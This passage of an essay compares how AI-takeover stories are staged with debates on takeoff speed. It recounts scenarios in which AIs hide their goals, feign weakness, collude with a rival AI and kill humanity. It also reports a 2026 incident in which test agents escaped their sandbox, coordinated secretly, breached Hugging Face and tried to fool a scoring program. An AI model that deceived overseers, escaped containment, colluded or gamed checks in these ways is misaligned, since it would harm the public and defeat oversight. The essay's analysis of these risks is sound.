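These people come closer to discovering the plot than anyone at Galvanic, and they argue over what the signs mean, which gives the story a contest like the one in *Writing Doom*. A rival is only two months behind them, so even the worried ones have a reason not to stop.

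### Six votes to four

In October somebody leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government joins the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, and researchers urge the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up America's lead. The reader then picks one of two branches under the heading "Choose Your Ending".

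In AI 2027's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so two members changing their votes would switch the story from one ending to the other.

After a vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. The copies now have to write to each other in English, which makes it hard to keep their earlier lies consistent. Dozens of outside experts join the safety team and question isolated copies about their research. The copies contradict one another, which gives the team enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds a less capable model whose reasoning people can read.

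After a vote to continue, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests, and by November the company is using it. Agent-5 might be able to launch a coup in December, but people could probably still switch it off, so it makes itself indispensable to officials instead, and nobody sees a strike. Agent-5 behaves more sensibly than Clippy, which rushed when it faced a similar choice on its first night.

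Kokotajlo's team deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 relies on office politics, useful advice and lobbying, and the team thinks the plot would still work if it were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same method with Sable. An AI's victory is harder for readers to dismiss as magic when it depends less on superhuman abilities.

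### The killing in three sentences

The narrator of AI 2027 calls December 2027 "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. Nobody can tell at the time, because the economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and people who warned about AI seem to have been wrong. In 2028, only DeepCent's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs secretly make a deal, and in 2029 they persuade America and China to replace them with a joint successor. People celebrate this as a peace agreement.

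For another few months that successor, Consensus-1, runs an economy of robots and factories while most people live in luxury. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are in the way and kills almost everyone within hours using biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the brains of the dead. AI 2027 tells all this in three sentences and about 70 words, which take 18 seconds to read at the speed used for Vinge's frigate.

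No character tries to resist, and the passage has no scene or dialogue. Cameron put the deaths into Sarah's nightmare because her fear of them drives *Terminator 2*. In *AI 2027*, the outcome was settled two and a half years earlier, and a longer account of the killing would suggest that something still depended on it. The brevity may make the ending easier to read without feeling much, but it directs attention to the vote, as Kokotajlo's team wants.

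### Clues and a single decision

In the middle of the Sable story, somebody might have caught the AI at many points. A safeguard raises no alarm, money goes missing, rival laboratories suffer strange failures, and police arrest a man for releasing a virus. Anyone who has read a detective story will treat these as clues and imagine an investigator putting them together. But Yudkowsky and Soares believe the takeover could have happened without any of this middle, and then there would have been no clues. They added time so that the reader could follow the AI, which also makes it look as if its victims had a chance to catch it.

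*AI 2027* also has clues, and its characters find some of them. It is more misleading in suggesting that a single meeting, with a date, a list of members and a vote count, decides the future. Other decisions in the story also matter. In March, engineers make Agent-3's reasoning unreadable without a committee decision, and according to the scenario's own notes, readable reasoning would have led to a more hopeful story. In the race ending, China offers major concessions in November in exchange for an agreement to pause, and the President refuses because America is winning. The narrator thinks people still have a plausible chance after both the vote and that refusal.

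The slowdown ending also takes more than the right vote. The safety team has to catch Agent-4 lying, and the President has to bring the other American companies under shared control. Kokotajlo's team says it was looking for the most plausible way people might keep control from the same starting point. It doesn't recommend this branch or endorse many of the choices people make in it.

The team has since written a story in which prevention takes much longer, *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 and presented in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe a plot in which America and China make a verified agreement to forbid a runaway intelligence explosion, and a cautious decade of research follows before superintelligence arrives in 2040. People drive the middle of this story, and they have to keep making the right choice for years. According to Axios' *First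 look* (2026), the team is also calling for delaying superintelligence in this way in reality.

### Disputing a step and disputing the argument

As with Branwen's story, a reader who knows that a virus could not work as Sable's does, or that no American government would form such a committee, may conclude that the danger is imaginary. Some invented numbers show when that conclusion follows. Suppose an AI with hidden goals had ten independent routes to power, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. Its chance of succeeding by at least one would be

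1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If a critic proved that one route was impossible, such as the one involving the virus or the one involving the committee, the chance would fall only to about 87 per cent. But all ten routes depend on the premise that an AI has goals of its own and has hidden them. If a critic showed that this premise had only a 10 per cent chance of being true, the total would fall to about 9 per cent.

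Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction. They rest their case on the arguments in the first part of the book and offer only the story's ending as a prediction. They invite anyone who is unpersuaded to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to give good goals to, or unrealistically weak. A successful objection on either of those points would damage their case most. Alexander's complaint about parallel scaling applies partly to the plot and partly to the argument, because the technique is a plot detail that represents their belief that an AI could become dangerous too suddenly for anyone to notice.

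This defence risks protecting a story from all criticism, since a writer can always replace a failed step with another. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the companion page to the video, lists an essay by three of the book's critics under the title "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". To avoid that charge, a defender has to name in advance the steps every version needs, and accept that evidence against those steps counts against the story.

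Kokotajlo's team cannot rely on the ending to defend its story in quite the same way, because it meant the details as forecasts. It offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios and asked critics to branch off from the point where they thought the story first went wrong. Showing that coding AIs will arrive later than March 2027 would reveal a real error in *AI 2027*, but the same events could still happen later.

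## Which distortions matter, on the evidence about speed and audiences

*AI 2027* gave dates that critics could check. Films are rarely so definite, and whether their staging misleads anyone depends on how a real takeover would go. A thirty-year war is a distortion if the AI would win in a second, but so is a one-second strike if people would lose control over decades. Researchers and commentators hold at least three views on this, and a device that is harmless on one view can be badly misleading on another.

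### If the takeoff is fast

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the best-known version of the fast view, in which an AI designs a better version of itself, that version designs a better one still, and the result is soon far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky had defended a similar position since at least 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts that Hanson expected a change like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started measuring.

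Yudkowsky argues partly from evolution. The steps from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but the first made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had never been selecting for technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability, whereas AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would pick up such gains along the way.

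Yudkowsky also argues that a smooth process could look sudden from outside. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. The AI thinks it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, so its best plan is to act stupid for a year. People watching the economy would see slightly disappointing growth until the AI defeated them.

If this is right, the most misleading stories are those in which people learn of the takeover and then fight it. They fight after the strike in the *Terminator* films and during it in *The Final Reckoning*. *Universal Paperclips*, where the takeover takes a single click, is much less misleading, and so is Branwen's story, in which a researcher spends the decisive week arguing online.

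### If control slips away gradually

In that debate, Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Output was then doubling about every 25 years, or growing 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years means growing 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one means 100 per cent. If he was right, there would be several very strange years before the most extreme one, and governments would have time to react. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

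His earlier *What failure looks like* (2019) describes the two scenarios for losing control that Vox compared with *Terminator*. In the first, machines keep getting better at whatever people can measure. Police forces reduce complaints, partly by suppressing them. Investors own shares in very profitable companies, but their advisers mislead them into believing that their money has an effect. People do get richer for a while, so informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something is.

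The second scenario ends abruptly. AI systems that seek influence behave well as long as that serves them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which society can't recover. Christiano also describes a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens. A director could film that scene almost as he wrote it, because it has a witness who understands what has happened, lasts a minute or two, and needs no robots.

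In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the process to delegating work to 100 billion new employees. Together they would be much more powerful than humans and would not want anyone to reverse the change. His interviewer contrasted this with the idea that one day all humans "wake up dead".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, goes further and argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any single great advance in AI or any openly hostile AI. Ordinary incentives would be enough if companies and states kept replacing people with machines.

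If an AI takeover would be gradual, the most misleading devices are those that give it a date. *Terminator 2* names a day in August 1997, Branwen puts a clock in his headings, and the Entity takes one arsenal after another. Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* would mislead in a different way, by skipping the years that would contain the whole story. The race ending of *AI 2027* is less misleading than most, because its AI makes itself indispensable and nobody sees a strike.

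The labels "sudden" and "gradual" don't divide people neatly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, lists the writer Holden Karnofsky among those who expect a sudden takeover, though the journalist Timothy B. Lee says Karnofsky does not expect a fast takeoff. Both can be right, because a slow takeoff can still end in a very short strike.

### If there is no turning point

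Lee thinks there will be no decisive moment. His Understanding AI article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024) begins with *The Imitation Game*, the film about Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. In the film, Turing works with about six people. He has an idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German codes in under three minutes. The real effort took months of refinement, and thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park.

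Lee thinks Bostrom's story has the same faults. He points out that AI was already helping to build its successors in 2024 without any explosion. He counted more than 30 places in Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models where the company had used earlier or related models to produce or filter training data. The human staff still grew, with 736 people credited in the paper, compared with about 170 for Llama 2. Lee concludes that a takeoff in "minutes, hours, or days", Bostrom's phrase, no longer makes sense.

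He makes two further objections. The first is that companies sell many separate copies of a model, so a person facing a hostile AI could ask another AI for help, much as a chess player with an engine can hold off another engine. The second is that useful systems don't need broad goals. For example, a self-driving car can decide when to cross a double yellow line while people choose its destination.

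When Lee calls the sudden moment a film convention, he is talking about how the story starts, so he doesn't contradict the idea that a sudden takeover is hard to film. Screenwriters like an abrupt event that sets the story in motion, such as a spider bite or a red pill, and Syd Field put one at the end of the first act. They avoid an abrupt event that decides the outcome, because it would leave them without a second act. Film-makers have used triggering events like Skynet's awakening at 2:14 a.m. for decades, but they have hardly ever used a decisive one like Yudkowsky's "same second".

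If Lee is right, the worst distortion is a lone machine that changes overnight, as HQU does at three in the morning and Sable during its 16-hour run. Telling the story from the machine's point of view makes this worse, because it turns a product with thousands of contributors and many copies into one character with a plan. A six-to-four vote in a single company is also suspect, although *AI 2027* includes a rival and spreads the work over years.

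One of Lee's readers pointed out a weakness in his argument. AI may make little difference while people still do some essential part of the work, but a great deal of difference once they do none of it. If so, we could learn little from a long record of gradual change about what happens when the last human bottleneck is removed. Lee had already argued that machines will be doing most of the work by then, so the last step should be small. But its size depends on how much the remaining people slow the work down. If machines do 95 per cent of a project instantly and people need a month for the rest, removing the people shortens the project from a month to almost nothing.

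None of these views supports the familiar story in which people recover from defeat in a surprise attack and win, even though the story appears to illustrate them. On the fast view, nobody is left to recover. In Christiano's first scenario, people can no longer steer events well enough to try, and his second leaves "no opportunity to course-correct afterwards". Lee doubts that the defeat will happen.

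### What the evidence of 2026 says about speed

Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, has become much more worried about a fast one. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw "a meaningful risk" of rapid acceleration leading to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented this as a warning from a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff.

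His reason was the possible automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take anything from several months to several years. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reported his estimate that six months of fully automated work could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the appearance of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. That would be about eighteen times the average pace of those years. On 17 November, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his estimate of about 10% for 2027. She also quoted him on the laboratories' work on algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now".

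These are one expert's judgements, and he calls his own forecast extremely uncertain. His timescale is months, and even the alarming version of his view includes half a year of takeoff that a screenwriter could portray.

Several economic and mathematical models of the same year ask when AI research would speed itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace the loops by which better AI leads to more research and so to better AI. The result depends on multiplying the strength of each link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI which is 10 per cent better raises research output by 5 per cent, and that this makes the next AI 4 per cent better. The product of the two links is 0.4. The next round adds 1.6 per cent, the one after that 0.64, and the total settles at about

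10% ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17%

If the product were 1.2 instead, each round would add more than the one before, and progress would accelerate without an outside push. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues found that the real loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, although they seemed to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI may improve at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at other valuable work.

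A product above 1 is still not enough for the near-vertical curve that people often draw. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points to the "generation time", meaning how long it takes to go once round the loop. Growth can shoot up towards infinity at a definite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A simple series shows why. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is

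6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

and infinitely many generations fit into a single year. If every generation takes six months, ten of them take five years, however impressive each one is. The same happens in the end if the time falls to a month and stops there, perhaps because a training run can't go any faster. Ord finds that growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical, a possibility he thinks people have neglected.

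Yudkowsky had challenged the assumption of a fixed generation time long before. He asked whether minds running a million times as fast as ours would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. In 20.9 hours, they would have as much time to think as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. But chips also need factories and experiments, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that these would limit the rate of progress at such speeds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists factors that could slow the feedback loop, such as energy, data, hardware, the number of experiments people can run and human decisions. It concludes that positive feedback alone doesn't imply runaway growth.

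A takeoff could still be hard to see coming. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the point at which progress begins to amplify itself, and finds that a system can pass it before anyone observes an acceleration. Progress can also be very fast without passing that point. The process may sustain itself across the industry, through improvements that companies share, even when it doesn't in any one company. The television season planned in *Writing Doom* is about stopping the first dangerous laboratory, but in that case there would be no single laboratory to stop.

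The evidence therefore counts most strongly against a takeoff in minutes or hours starting from systems like those of 2026, and much less against one that takes months. It has almost no bearing on how long the strike would last. This makes the overnight awakening, rather than the instant defeat, the hardest scene for a writer to defend.

### Five days in July

An event in July 2026 allows a small comparison with these stories, although it was not a takeover. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Going by the films and stories, such an event should happen out of sight and very fast.

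OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describe the following events. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving each other messages during training | By 26 May one internal team had seen some of this, and some forbidden internet access |
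| 26–27 June | Broke into an internal service | An alert went off, and staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the break-in and took the service offline. Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
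| 19–20 July | Gained further control inside OpenAI's systems | New alerts led OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The attack lasted about three days. A 55-minute second act would compress that about 79 times, which is ordinary for a film. From the first message on the new board to the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly nine a minute day and night. About 700 of them joined the attack. So a person could not have followed every exchange, but the whole event took longer than the Entity's campaign in *The Final Reckoning*.

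"Offscreen" is closer to the truth. The agents' messages were on OpenAI's own systems, and people had seen pieces of the pattern weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Agents in the resumed tests reached the internet on 8 July, and twelve days later OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. The full reports came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, and still differed about the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, while Wijk and colleagues thought they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

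The part that people missed had more plot than any of the human scenes. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look honest, because they believed the scoring program would check. One agent handed out assignments, and others deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have submitted their first answer and passed.

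The incident bears on two of Lee's arguments about staging. Lee had imagined a science chatbot suggesting that its user hack into another organisation's data centre, and saw no reason anybody would give it the power to do so. Nobody meant to give these agents that power either, but they found it themselves. He also expected separate copies of a model to limit one another, but here copies that were supposed to be isolated worked together.

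The incident also partly supports *Robopocalypse*, whose early malfunctions seemed like a plot convenience. Real systems that are neither patient nor especially careful can cause alarming incidents before anything worse happens. The incident doesn't show that a more capable AI would. Christiano warned in 2019 that if people dealt well with small failures, they might see no medium-sized ones before a catastrophe. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last.

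The July incident partly supports a complaint about the Sable story. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objected that only the AI in the story adapts. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies always blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus expected job losses, scams and other disruptions to alarm the public before superintelligence arrived, and thought a sharp jump in ability far from certain. OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents' work when Hugging Face announced the breach, but it did so four days later, and outside investigators were reading the agents' reasoning by the end of the month. It looks hard to defend a story in which people remain unaware for three years of agents like these, which rarely tried to deceive anyone. Sable is far more careful,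 so its story may be more plausible than Kraus's objection suggests.

A film-maker could use these events as the middle of a film without making the AI weak or the humans heroic. The staff, all security professionals, see an alert and reasonably decide to carry on. They fix a fault and restart the test. A few days later they write to the victim to ask whether they themselves have been harmed. Viewers who knew what was on the message board would feel the suspense of Hitchcock's bomb under the table, because they would know about a danger that the characters had missed.

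### Whether the staging changes what people believe

A distortion does harm only if people come away believing it. The nearest historical parallel is *The Day After*, Nicholas Meyer's television film about a nuclear war, which about 100 million Americans watched on ABC on 20 November 1983. It presents the same problem as a story about a sudden takeover, because the missiles determine the outcome in minutes and no character can fight them. Meyer spends roughly the first half on ordinary life around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, shows the strike briefly, and then follows survivors as they sicken and die.

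His film uses survivor framing but leaves out the usual regrouping and victory. It closes with a caption stating that a real attack would probably be worse than the one shown. The caption is an unusually direct correction of a distortion, and it takes only a few seconds of screen time. A film about an AI takeover could include a similar caption about its survivors.

The most famous viewer was Ronald Reagan, who saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". People have since linked the film to his later arms agreements with the Soviet Union, but he also received a military briefing on plans for nuclear war that autumn, and his diary isn't enough to separate the effects of the two. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast, and found little change in public opinion.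 This may be because the broadcast followed weeks of publicity and most people already thought that a nuclear war would be terrible.

Fewer people have settled views about AI takeover, which could make audiences easier to influence. But polls before and after a broadcast can only measure the effect of the film as a whole, not whether the pace of the attack or the survivors made any difference. Individual reactions, such as that of the critic frightened by *The Final Reckoning*, cannot show this either.

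To isolate the effect of one storytelling device, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch different versions of the same story. The strike might take a minute in one version and a month in another, with the same AI, deaths and running time. A second pair could differ only in whether a survivor narrates. If 50 per cent of viewers of one version thought that people could recover after losing control, and 55 per cent of viewers of the other did, researchers would need about 1,600 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A ten-point difference would require about 400 per version.

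A study of viewers would be more useful if it asked when they think people could still have prevented the takeover, what sign those people would have had at the time, and whether there would be another chance afterwards. Asking viewers how worried they are would miss most of the distortions, because two equally frightened people can draw opposite conclusions about what to do. The question about another chance should come first, because a belief in second chances is the one belief here that neither Yudkowsky's view nor Christiano's supports.
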